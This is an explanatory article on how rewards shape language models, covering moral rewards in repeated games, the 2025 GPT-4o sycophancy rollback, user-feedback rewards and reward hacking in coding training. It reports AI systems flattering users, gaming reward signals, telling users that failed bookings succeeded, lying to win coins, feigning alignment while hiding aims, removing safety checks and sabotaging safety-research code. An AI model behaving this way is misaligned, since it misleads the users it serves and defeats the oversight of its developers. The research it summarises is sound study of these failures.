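Researchers can give each agent a reward based on a single moral theory and let agents with different theories play one another, instead of having several theories vote on one agent's actions. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) did this with simple Q-learning agents in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They later used similar rewards to train a language model.

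### Playing the same dilemma many times

In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, the same two players choose between cooperating and defecting round after round. The language-model experiment used these payoffs, with the row player's points first:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The 2023 simulations gave one more point to any player whose partner defected, but defecting in any single round still gained a player one point. Repetition matters because the other player can retaliate in later rounds. The tit-for-tat strategy, for example, cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. Over ten rounds against it, a player who always defects earns 4 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 13. A player who always cooperates earns 30.

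### Moral theories written as rewards

Tennant and colleagues compared a selfish agent with five agents whose rewards expressed a moral theory. Three of the five had rewards based on virtue ethics, the theory that conduct should be judged by character traits.

| Agent | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own payoff |
| Utilitarian | The sum of both payoffs |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
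| Virtue (equality) | The equality score of the two payoffs, which is 1 when they are equal |
| Virtue (kindness) | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |
| Virtue (mixed) | Half the equality reward plus half a kindness bonus, rescaled to 1 |

Each pair of agents played 10,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated every pairing 100 times. The selfish agent learned to defect against everyone. The utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed agents always ended up cooperating with one another, but the selfish agent exploited all four in every run.

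The equality agent protected itself by defecting against the selfish one. However, two equality agents ended in mutual defection in half the runs, and their reward formula scores a 2–2 result as highly as 3–3. The equality agent also exploited the more cooperative agents in 15–20% of runs. It slowly became cooperative with longer training, but within 10,000 rounds it produced less equality than agents rewarded for kindness or for the total payoff.

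The deontological agent always cooperated with a selfish partner and was exploited, which is odd because its norm permits retaliation. After a partner defects, the agent's formula assigns 0 to both cooperating and defecting, so its constant cooperation probably reflects how the program breaks ties.

The payoffs also affected how the selfish agent treated its partners. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where mutual defection is the worst result for both players, it reached mutual cooperation with those four moral agents in over 40% of runs. In the Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation pays best, it did so in over 55% of runs.

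### Training a language model against tit-for-tat

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used the utilitarian and deontological rewards to train Gemma2-2b-it, a small open language model from Google. Each prompt contained the payoff table, both players' last moves, and a question about which action would achieve the highest score. The prompts labelled cooperation "action1" and defection "action2" and did not name the game, so that the model could not simply repeat material about the Prisoner's Dilemma from its pretraining data.

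The researchers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that makes well-rewarded answers more likely in small steps. A penalty also discouraged the model from departing far from its original behaviour, and the model lost 6 points for any answer other than the two actions. Training lasted 1,000 episodes, each with five rounds against tit-for-tat or three against another model that was also learning. The researchers averaged the results over five runs.

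| Reward | Conduct learned against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|
| Own payoff | Defected |
| Deontological: −3 for defecting after the partner cooperated | Almost never broke the norm, and mostly cooperated |
| Utilitarian: both players' payoffs | Cooperated |
| Own payoff with the deontological penalty | Cooperated about half the time, and avoided breaking the norm |

Results against another learning model were similar, although the utilitarian and combined rewards led to slightly more defection.

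A patient player would cooperate with tit-for-tat, because cooperating earns 30 points and defecting earns only 13. The training probably credited each answer only with the points from that round, which would make defecting look one point better every time.

The same explanation fits the combined reward. After the partner cooperates, defecting gains 1 point but loses 3, so the model should cooperate. After the partner defects, defecting gains 1 point and loses none, so the model should defect. This rule is tit-for-tat. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate forever, defect forever or alternate between cooperating and defecting, depending on their starting moves. Since each episode began with random previous moves, the model would cooperate about half the time and earn an average of 2 points per round, instead of the 3 it could have earned by always cooperating.

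The norm therefore prevailed wherever it applied, because its penalty exceeded the one-point gain, and the payoff decided everything else.

Designers can also settle the trade-off before training. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025) used economic formulas to calculate what a selfish player and a morally motivated player would do in a version of the dilemma where the players move in turn. They trained GPT-4o to imitate these decisions, so the model did not have to discover them by trial and error.

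### Training away a selfish strategy

In another test, Tennant and colleagues trained models for 500 episodes on the models' own game payoff and then for 500 more on a moral reward. These models became more cooperative, but less so than models trained on a moral reward throughout. The paper reports that the two groups played similarly in later tests, but that the models trained first on their own payoff fell further short of both moral standards.

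Tennant and colleagues call this "unlearning", meaning a change in the model's priorities rather than a loss of knowledge. Some of the earlier habit seems to have persisted. When a prompt mentioned a game and the other player's last move but gave no payoffs, models retrained with the deontological reward were more likely than chance to answer defection with defection, whereas models trained only on that reward were more likely than chance to answer cooperation with cooperation.

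### Transfer to four other games

The researchers next tested the models on four games they had not trained on, with a partner who moved at random. They renamed the actions "action3" and "action4". The total payoff to both players shows how the games differ:

| Game | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 |
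| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Defective Coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 |

The deontological model almost always kept its norm in the new games. The utilitarian model cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs. In Defective Coordination, a player who always cooperates with a random partner produces an average total of 1 point per round, while one who always defects produces 4. The utilitarian model had learned the action that maximised the total in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not how to choose the action that would do so under different payoffs.

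The deontological result looks better partly because every game uses the same standard, which is not to defect after a partner cooperates. In Defective Coordination, the action called "defect" benefits both players if they both choose it, so refusing to defect protects nobody there but still counts as compliance.

Further tests suggest that the models had learned to favor particular labels and positions. When the researchers swapped the meanings of action1 and action2, the selfish model appeared very moral because it kept choosing action2. When they reversed the rows and columns of the payoff table, selfish models chose "cooperate" about as often as they had chosen "defect" before. The new names kept the original order, with the lower number for cooperation, so some of the apparent transfer could also reflect a preference for one position.

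### Greed from a cooperative start

A language model has already learned from much human writing, which might make it less greedy than an agent trained from scratch. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether this would last. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to maximise their own payoffs while playing copies of themselves. In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, all the models began more cooperative than a greedy player but became greedier during training. They also ended up greedy in two games about dividing goods.

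One of these, Trust-and-Split, lets the players talk. In each round they divide ten coins, which are worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other. A private rock-paper-scissors hand determines who values them more. Each player sends a message and then states how many coins it wants. If they ask for more than ten in total, they receive coins in proportion to their demands.

The best joint strategy is to tell the truth and give all the coins to the player who values them more. This produces 100 points per round, or an average of 50 per player if each gets the better hand equally often. When both players demand all the coins, they get five each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, and the average falls to 27.5. The trained models honestly revealed their hands and then asked for every coin.

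Piche and colleagues also rewarded models with the sum of both payoffs, as in the utilitarian reward. These models cooperated almost perfectly with one another, but greedy models took advantage of them:

| Pair in Trust-and-Split | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative and cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
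| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

### Advantage Alignment

Advantage Alignment is a training method that takes account of how the other agent will respond to being treated well or badly. It uses each player's advantage, which measures how much better that player did after a move than in comparable plays of the same game. The credit that an agent's move receives is

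credit = A_own + β × γ × A_other × S

A_own and A_other are the two players' advantages for the current round. S is the discounted sum of the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds, so it is positive if the agent has done well recently. β sets the strength of the additional term, and when β is 0 the agent learns only from its own payoff.

Suppose an agent gives up some coins, which gives it an advantage of −1 and its partner an advantage of +3. If the agent's own advantage in the only earlier round was +2 and γ is 0.9, then S is 1.8. With β at 1, the credit is −1 + 0.9 × 3 × 1.8, or about 3.9, so training makes generosity more likely after a good round. If the earlier advantage was −2, the credit is about −5.9, and training makes generosity less likely. The agent learns to return good treatment and to withhold generosity from players who exploit it.

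In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation earned 3 and mutual defection 1, agents trained this way averaged 2.96 points when playing themselves. Agents trained without the additional term averaged 1.0. A new agent trained to earn as much as possible against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate. A new agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B learned to cheat. GPT-OSS-120B is a much larger open model from OpenAI, which the researchers set to low reasoning effort. The new agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model believed it and gave up coins.

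Each agent is still trying to increase its own payoff, so the method doesn't use a moral reward. When the researchers paired Advantage Alignment agents with players that always cooperated in the other splitting game, the agents averaged 134 points and the cooperators averaged 103. A deontological agent that followed the norm against exploiting cooperators should not do this.

Training was also unreliable. In two of the eight Trust-and-Split runs, agents ended up playing greedily, which accounts for much of the gap between 41.6 and 50. When β was too high, agents could increase the additional term by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative advantages is positive. Three attempts to train another model, Olmo3 7B, with the same settings ended in malformed output. The method also needs both players' rewards during training, which competing companies might not share, although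 the trained agent can play without them.

### Opponents and teachers

A tit-for-tat player makes defection less profitable, but it doesn't judge defection to be wrong. It copies its opponent's last move even if that move was a mistake. A teacher approves or disapproves of conduct and need not be affected by it. Another delivery robot could make the shortcut slower by blocking the garden path, or it could report the first robot for damaging flowers. The report would provide a judgement that the first robot could learn from even if its delivery time stayed the same. Punishment in the berry game both reduced an agent's reward and showed what the group disapproved of.

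None of the players in the experiments above acted as a teacher. In the deontological reward, the partner's last move determines whether the norm applies, but the designers set the −3 penalty for breaking it. Advantage Alignment uses the partner's gains and losses, but not the partner's approval or disapproval.

*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) trains a model on the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and adds a teacher that does not play, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scores the model's moral reasoning from 0 to 4. The training reward is the game payoff plus a weighted version of this score. The score partly reflects whether the reasoning supports the chosen action. The researchers did not check the scores against human moral judgements, so the scores cannot be treated as a substitute for human feedback. Human feedback could be added through a learned reward model, which *A Roadmap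 for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) proposes integrating with predefined moral rewards.

### Moral theories in unfamiliar scenarios

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) removed the opponent and the payoff. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, to choose between two actions in written dilemmas according to utilitarian, deontological or virtue ethics. For example, a soldier can kill or spare a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. The utilitarian answer in their data is to kill him, while the other two theories favour sparing him.

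The model received +3 for the answer that matched the chosen theory, −1 for the other answer and −3 for an unclear one. It also received 0.3 for each of the theory's keywords in its reasoning, up to a total of 2. A wrong answer could therefore score at most 1, less than a correct answer with no keywords. But the model could get the keyword bonus by using a word like "duty" without reasoning about duties.

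An and Du trained a separate model for each theory on 119 scenarios and tested it on 50 new ones:

| Target theory | Score before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontological | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue | 0.586 | 0.586 |

An and Du first measured how well the model's choices matched each theory, then applied a formula that exaggerates differences and makes the three scores add up to 1. The scores are therefore not percentages of correct answers. The exaggeration can be large, depending on a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, for instance, raw matches of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3 would become about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02.

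The utilitarian improvement is still large, and the model made its choices without a prompt specifying which theory to follow. The deontological result is less reliable because the score peaked halfway through training and then fell. An and Du picked the best score on the same 50 scenarios they used for the final test, which tends to overstate performance. Claude Sonnet 4 had also labelled which action each theory favoured, so the models learned to match another language model's interpretation of the theories. The virtue model did not improve, possibly because the original model already leaned toward virtue ethics.

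### From small games to other conduct

The new scenarios in MoralReason came from the same dataset as the training ones and used the same two-option format, so they test whether a model can apply a theory to a new story, but not whether it would act on the theory when doing so meant giving something up. The games do require such a sacrifice, but a model's behavior in them can depend heavily on how they are presented. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) cites experiments in which changing the story around a game dramatically changed a model's strategy, even though the payoffs stayed the same.

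Gemma's training still had some effect when Tennant and colleagues replaced the payoff table with a choice between cleaning the house with a flatmate and waiting for the flatmate to clean it alone. The selfish model still leaned toward waiting and the moral models toward helping, but their choices were closer to random than with the table. This is only weak evidence that the training taught something about cooperation, because the researchers again called the options action3 and action4, in the same order.

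For models without this training, behavior in one game also does not reliably predict behavior in another. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 adjusted to an opponent who always defected in a public goods game, where players contribute to a shared fund, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it defected whatever its opponent did.

Apart from GPT-4o, the models trained in these studies had between 2 and 8 billion parameters, so larger models might depend less on labels and layout. A researcher could test this by changing the order and names of the options in the flatmate example and varying how much the model gains by leaving the work to someone else. A model that had learned not to exploit a cooperative flatmate should help in every version, while one that had learned to pick the first option would help only when helping came first.

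## The GPT-4o update and its competing feedback signals

The models in those games learned from payoffs and from moral rewards that researchers had written in advance. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT partly on people's reactions to their answers. In April 2025 an update made one of them, GPT-4o, so sycophantic that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, including a new reward based on users' ratings.

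### From rollout to withdrawal

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Users soon complained of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes one user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more worrying reports, including one in which ChatGPT praised a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls.

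Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. That version, from late March, was also sycophantic, though less so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, including the March one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose the March update's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

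### How comparisons become a reward

To train a reward model, developers usually show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. A neural network then learns to give each answer a score, r, so that the differences in score predict people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, the two-option case of the choice formula used earlier to infer hidden rewards, with the reliability β set to 1. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, A's fitted score is about 0.41 higher than B's. Adding 10 to every score would not change the predicted preferences, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

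Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for departing too far from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse an ideal version of this step of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In this version, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(k × r), where r is the answer's score and k is the strength of the optimisation, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

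This can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose a user states a false belief, the original model agrees with it 30% of the time, and 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer. Agreement rises to 39% with k at 1 and to 76% with k at 5. If only 40% of raters had preferred the agreeing answer, training with k at 5 would have cut agreement to about 5%.

A thumbs-up differs from a comparison because the user sees only one answer. Developers can train a separate model to predict the probability of a thumbs-up and use its prediction as another reward. OpenAI has not explained exactly how it turned its ratings into a reward.

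### A useful signal that reverses a choice

OpenAI uses several reward signals in one training run. They measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published description of how its models should behave). The relative weights of these signals affect what the model learns.

In this invented example, the primary reward has a weight of 0.6 and predicted user approval has a weight of 0.4:

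| Request | Answer | Primary reward | User approval | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a printer | Steps that work | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Fix a printer | Steps that fail | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Assess a soggy cereal café | Candid | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Assess a soggy cereal café | Flattering | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

The printer instructions that fail score slightly higher on the primary reward, and adding users' ratings corrects the mistake. A developer who tested the new signal on practical questions like this would think it an improvement. But with the same weight on users' ratings, flattery scores higher than candour on the café question, where candour would have won on the primary reward alone.

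The flattering answer scores higher only if the weight on user approval is above one third. At a weight of 0.3, the candid answer scores 0.71 and the flattering one 0.69. Suppose the developer also gives the model a memory of earlier conversations, so it can tailor its flattery and raise predicted approval from 0.9 to 1.0. The flattering answer then scores 0.72 and is chosen. Neither the memory nor the new reward at this weight would have changed the outcome alone, so testing them separately would have missed the problem.

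### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

The update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes "may have played a part" in the model's sycophancy when combined. The company believed that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

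The update included an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's launch tests did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI could know both of these facts directly.

OpenAI could have tested the suspected cause with an ablation, by retraining the model without the new reward, keeping everything else the same and comparing the results. It published neither an ablation nor the weights, and did not describe the primary reward signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from user ratings. Georgetown Law also cites Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who wrote that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. The system message would be a separate cause from the reward.

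Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a firmer account in the *New York Times*, reporting that OpenAI teams examined the update and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, so its report is useful support for the company's explanation, though it doesn't settle how the changes interacted.

### Testers who disagreed with users

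Before the launch, OpenAI gave a small number of users the new model in an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different people. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily. However, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company launched the model because of the favourable user tests and later called that decision "the wrong call".

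The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI said that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three of the employees interviewed said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

The user tests were a weaker check than they seemed because they were not fully independent of the model's training. OpenAI's A/B tests count side-by-side preferences, patterns of use, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also one of the model's rewards in training. The expert testers applied a different standard, and the Model Spec already included guidance against sycophancy.

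All of this was human feedback, but the people giving it were judging different things. A user rated an answer to their own question, a tester judged the model's general manner, and OpenAI wrote the Model Spec's rule without seeing either. User approval outweighed the other feedback in the decision to launch, and probably in the training too. The complaints after launch came from OpenAI's most vocal users, so they don't show that most people disliked the new model.

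### Hearts, helpfulness and goodbyes

The closest published substitute for the missing ablation is *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, in which Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used a helpfulness reward weighted at 0.7 and a safety reward weighted at 0.3, both based on expert annotators' judgements. The versions differed only in the weight of a third reward, which predicted whether a user would give an answer a heart emoji. Each reward model scored answers to its own set of prompts.

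The researchers trained the heart predictor on a million examples from Meta's chatbot. They then gave the three versions to real users, with at least a million prompts for each:

| Weight on hearts | Helpfulness weight as a share of the total | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 64% | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
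| 0.3 | 54% | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The weight on helpfulness never changed, but its share of the total fell as the new reward grew. This is one way an extra signal could weaken a primary one, as OpenAI suspected. Safety scores also fell in both versions trained for hearts. Han and colleagues nevertheless describe the 28% gain as compatible with maintaining helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in helpfulness.

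People often gave hearts to friendly messages at the end of a conversation. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving, sometimes in every turn, which is a clear case of reward hacking. Both versions trained for hearts also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

The experiment shows that training a model on user approval can make it less helpful in annotators' judgment. It is weaker evidence about flattery because Han and colleagues did not measure whether the model agreed with users' mistakes. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so the 28% increase meant about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages.

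### Flattery for the users who reward it

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used simulated users to test for worse behaviour than the farewells. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained for safety, on conversations that the simulated users had rated very positively or very negatively. The conversations covered therapy, booking a trip, deciding whether to do something harmful, and politics.

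When every simulated user gave feedback that the model could exploit, the model learned harmful behavior within a few rounds. It encouraged therapy users to act on violent or self-destructive urges, and it told booking users that their failed bookings had succeeded. The booking users approved of the false answer because they rated it without seeing the error message.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from details in their background and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. A developer looking at average behaviour could easily miss this. The model also scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

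Adding existing safety data did little to prevent the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data. In another attempt, a second language model removed harmful conversations before training. This stopped the booking assistant from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to talk people out of booking instead.

Williams and colleagues chose the simulated users' tendencies themselves, and they acknowledge that some were unrealistic. The results therefore show what a model can learn from exploitable approval, but not how often real users give it. The researchers argue that even a small minority of users giving such approval could be enough for a model to learn from it.

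### Who rates the answer

Comparisons made by paid raters can also reward agreement with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that people, and the reward models trained on their choices, sometimes preferred a well-written answer that confirmed a user's mistake over one that corrected it. If OpenAI's primary signal relied on such comparisons, it may have limited sycophancy while still rewarding some of it.

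Shapira and colleagues measured how common the problem was using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several new answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest. Training on human feedback can therefore reduce or increase sycophancy, depending on what the raters reward.

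Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that raters reward agreement most when they wrote the prompt themselves, because they may share the mistaken belief it expresses. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts, so the conjecture would explain why adding these ratings to other human judgements might increase sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the earlier example, where 60% of raters preferred agreement, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the advantage and keep the rate of agreement at its original 30%. The penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement, and the model might learn to exploit the detector's errors. A similar penalty reduced sycophancy in earlier work, but Shapira and colleagues have not tested whether their version preserves more of the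 benefits of training.

### After the withdrawal

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Georgetown Law noted that by July 2025 the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

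GPT-5, which became the default model that August, was less validating and pushed back more against delusions, but some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year.

A model that flatters less may still agree with users' mistakes. Clubic's *« Tu as raison »* describes a 2026 study in which researchers found separate internal representations of flattery, sycophantic agreement and justified agreement. The researchers could strengthen or weaken each one with little effect on the others.

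Long-term satisfaction may not solve the problem either. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) summarises a Stanford study published in *Science* in which 11 language models approved of users' conduct 49 percentage points more often than people did. On about 2,000 Reddit posts where most commenters had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

The study also included experiments with 2,405 participants. After one conversation with a flattering model, people were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make up. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. Counting return visits could therefore reward the same flattery as counting thumbs-up ratings, and neither measure would include feedback from the other person in the conflict.

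## Coding rewards and human feedback in language-model training

People may approve of a flattering answer even if its code doesn't work, so developers also train language models on verifiable rewards, which a program calculates by a fixed rule. For a maths problem, the program compares the model's final answer with the known correct answer. For a coding problem, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. The reward is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. It is an environmental reward, like the points in Pac-Man.

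Coding rewards cost little to produce and don't depend on a rater's taste or mood. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) call them essential to training reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. But a program that tracks people without their consent can pass every test of whether it works, so developers still need human feedback to teach a model which requests to refuse, how to explain its work and when to admit doubt.

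Tests can also fail to show whether a model has solved the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that a pass-or-fail check compresses a complicated set of values into very little information. A model that finds a way to pass without solving the problem gets the same reward as one that solved it.

### Cheating that spread beyond coding

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They started with a pretrained model, which had learned to predict text but had no training as an assistant, and described ways to cheat on programming tasks to it in either synthetic documents or its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training programme.

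The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to, in situations unrelated to passing tests. When the researchers asked it simple questions about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about appearing aligned while hiding harmful aims. It cooperated with malicious actors, and when it worked as a coding agent on safety research, including the code for the study itself, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

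These figures show that rewarding a model for passing tests can change its behavior well outside those tests, at least if it has not yet had safety training. They do not measure how often ordinary training produces such a model, because the researchers had deliberately taught this one how to cheat.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then trained the model with human feedback on ordinary chat-style prompts. It behaved well in tests that resembled those chats, but the misconduct persisted in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools and takes a series of actions. A developer who tested it only in conversation could have concluded that the human feedback had eliminated the misconduct. Safety training on more varied prompts worked better, and so did preventing the cheating.

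### A weak grader and a strict one

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found a narrower effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They examined two copies of a model from the o3-mini family that had trained on the same programming tasks. One copy had a grader that missed a form of cheating, and that copy eventually tried to cheat about 80% of the time. The other had a stricter grader and almost never tried to cheat.

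Both copies scored 0% on the researchers' main test of misalignment, a set of 44 questions designed to draw out malicious or illegal suggestions. In more specific tests, the cheating copy became more likely to claim results from tools it could not use and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its objective. The copy with the strict grader became less likely to do either.

This comparison is useful because the tasks and the starting model were the same. Rewards from tests made the model's conduct better or worse depending on whether the grader caught the cheating. The choice of measure also matters, because cheating would have appeared to have no wider effect if the model had been judged on the 44 questions alone.

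Several differences could explain why Anthropic's result was more severe. Anthropic started with a pretrained model, taught it about cheating and used different tests. In other experiments, Wang and colleagues found that rewarding bad advice or insecure code caused more misalignment in an o3-mini model without safety training than in one with it. They suggest that the model's initial behaviour may matter more in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates written examples.

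### Do checkable rewards preserve safety?

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) reached a much more reassuring conclusion than the Anthropic study from the same month. They compared Qwen2.5 models before and after training on checkable maths or coding rewards. The models answered 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections, on subjects such as hate speech and physical danger. One program scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 4, and another judged whether it was harmful at all.

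On average, training on checkable rewards lowered the score by 0.02 and the share of harmful answers by 3 percentage points. Two models fine-tuned on written examples of reasoning became much worse, with the score rising by 0.83 and the share by 25 points.

The average hides some variation. These were the rates of harmful answers on the largest collection, which contained 1,000 prompts:

| Starting model | Before | After training on checkable rewards |
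|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 62.6% | 52.6% or 38.0%, depending on the algorithm |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.3% | 17.1% with maths, 14.9% with code |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9% | 15.7% |

The model that improved was a maths model that initially gave harmful answers most of the time. The safest starting model got worse on this collection, although its rates of harmful answers on the four smaller ones barely changed. Fine-tuning that model on written examples raised its rate even more, to 27.5% in one case and 50.3% in the other. But the two fine-tuned models also learned from different material, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the type of training.

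Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect safety to survive. With a penalty for departing from the original model, the ideal result of training is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(chance of success / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If safe and unsafe ways of answering are equally likely to succeed, training favours neither, and the share of unsafe answers stays the same.

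Suppose that 10% of a model's attempts at a coding task cheat, and that training makes each passing attempt nine times as likely relative to a failing one. If half of the honest attempts and half of the cheating attempts pass, cheating stays at 10%. If every cheating attempt passes but only a tenth of the honest ones do, cheating rises to about 36%. The theory's assumption that passing is independent of cheating is therefore least plausible where tasks are hard and the tests have loopholes.

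The two November studies are compatible because they examined different training conditions and different conduct:

| | MacDiarmid and colleagues | Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Pretrained, with added information about cheating | Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 32 billion parameters, some already trained to follow instructions |
| Tasks | Real coding tasks on which the model learned to cheat | Maths problems, and code in one case |
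| Cheating | Central to the experiment | Not measured |
| Conduct tested | Sabotage, cooperation with malicious actors, reasoning about goals | Written answers to harmful requests |

Cho and colleagues trained most of their models on maths. Khalifa and colleagues observe that in maths, matching the right answer is nearly the same as solving the problem, which leaves little to exploit. Cho and colleagues' results support the view that training with an accurate check need not make a model much more willing to answer harmful requests, but they cannot show whether a model that had learned to cheat would sabotage a research project.

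The theory has a similar limit because it treats each prompt separately. If a prompt about research carries no reward, the theory's ideal model responds to it as it did before training. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on code can change how it behaves on other prompts.

### When the cheating enters training

The order of training stages matters because a small flaw in an early stage can grow in a later one. Khalifa and colleagues tested this with a number puzzle that a model must solve by editing a short program. The model could also pass by changing the problem or the test. The researchers rewarded the model for passing and separately checked whether it had found a correct answer.

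The researchers trained eight models directly in this way, and only two learned to cheat. They then had models imitate solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before this training. o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it could not find an answer. The researchers kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the test, of which fewer than 200 (about 1.2%) were cheats.

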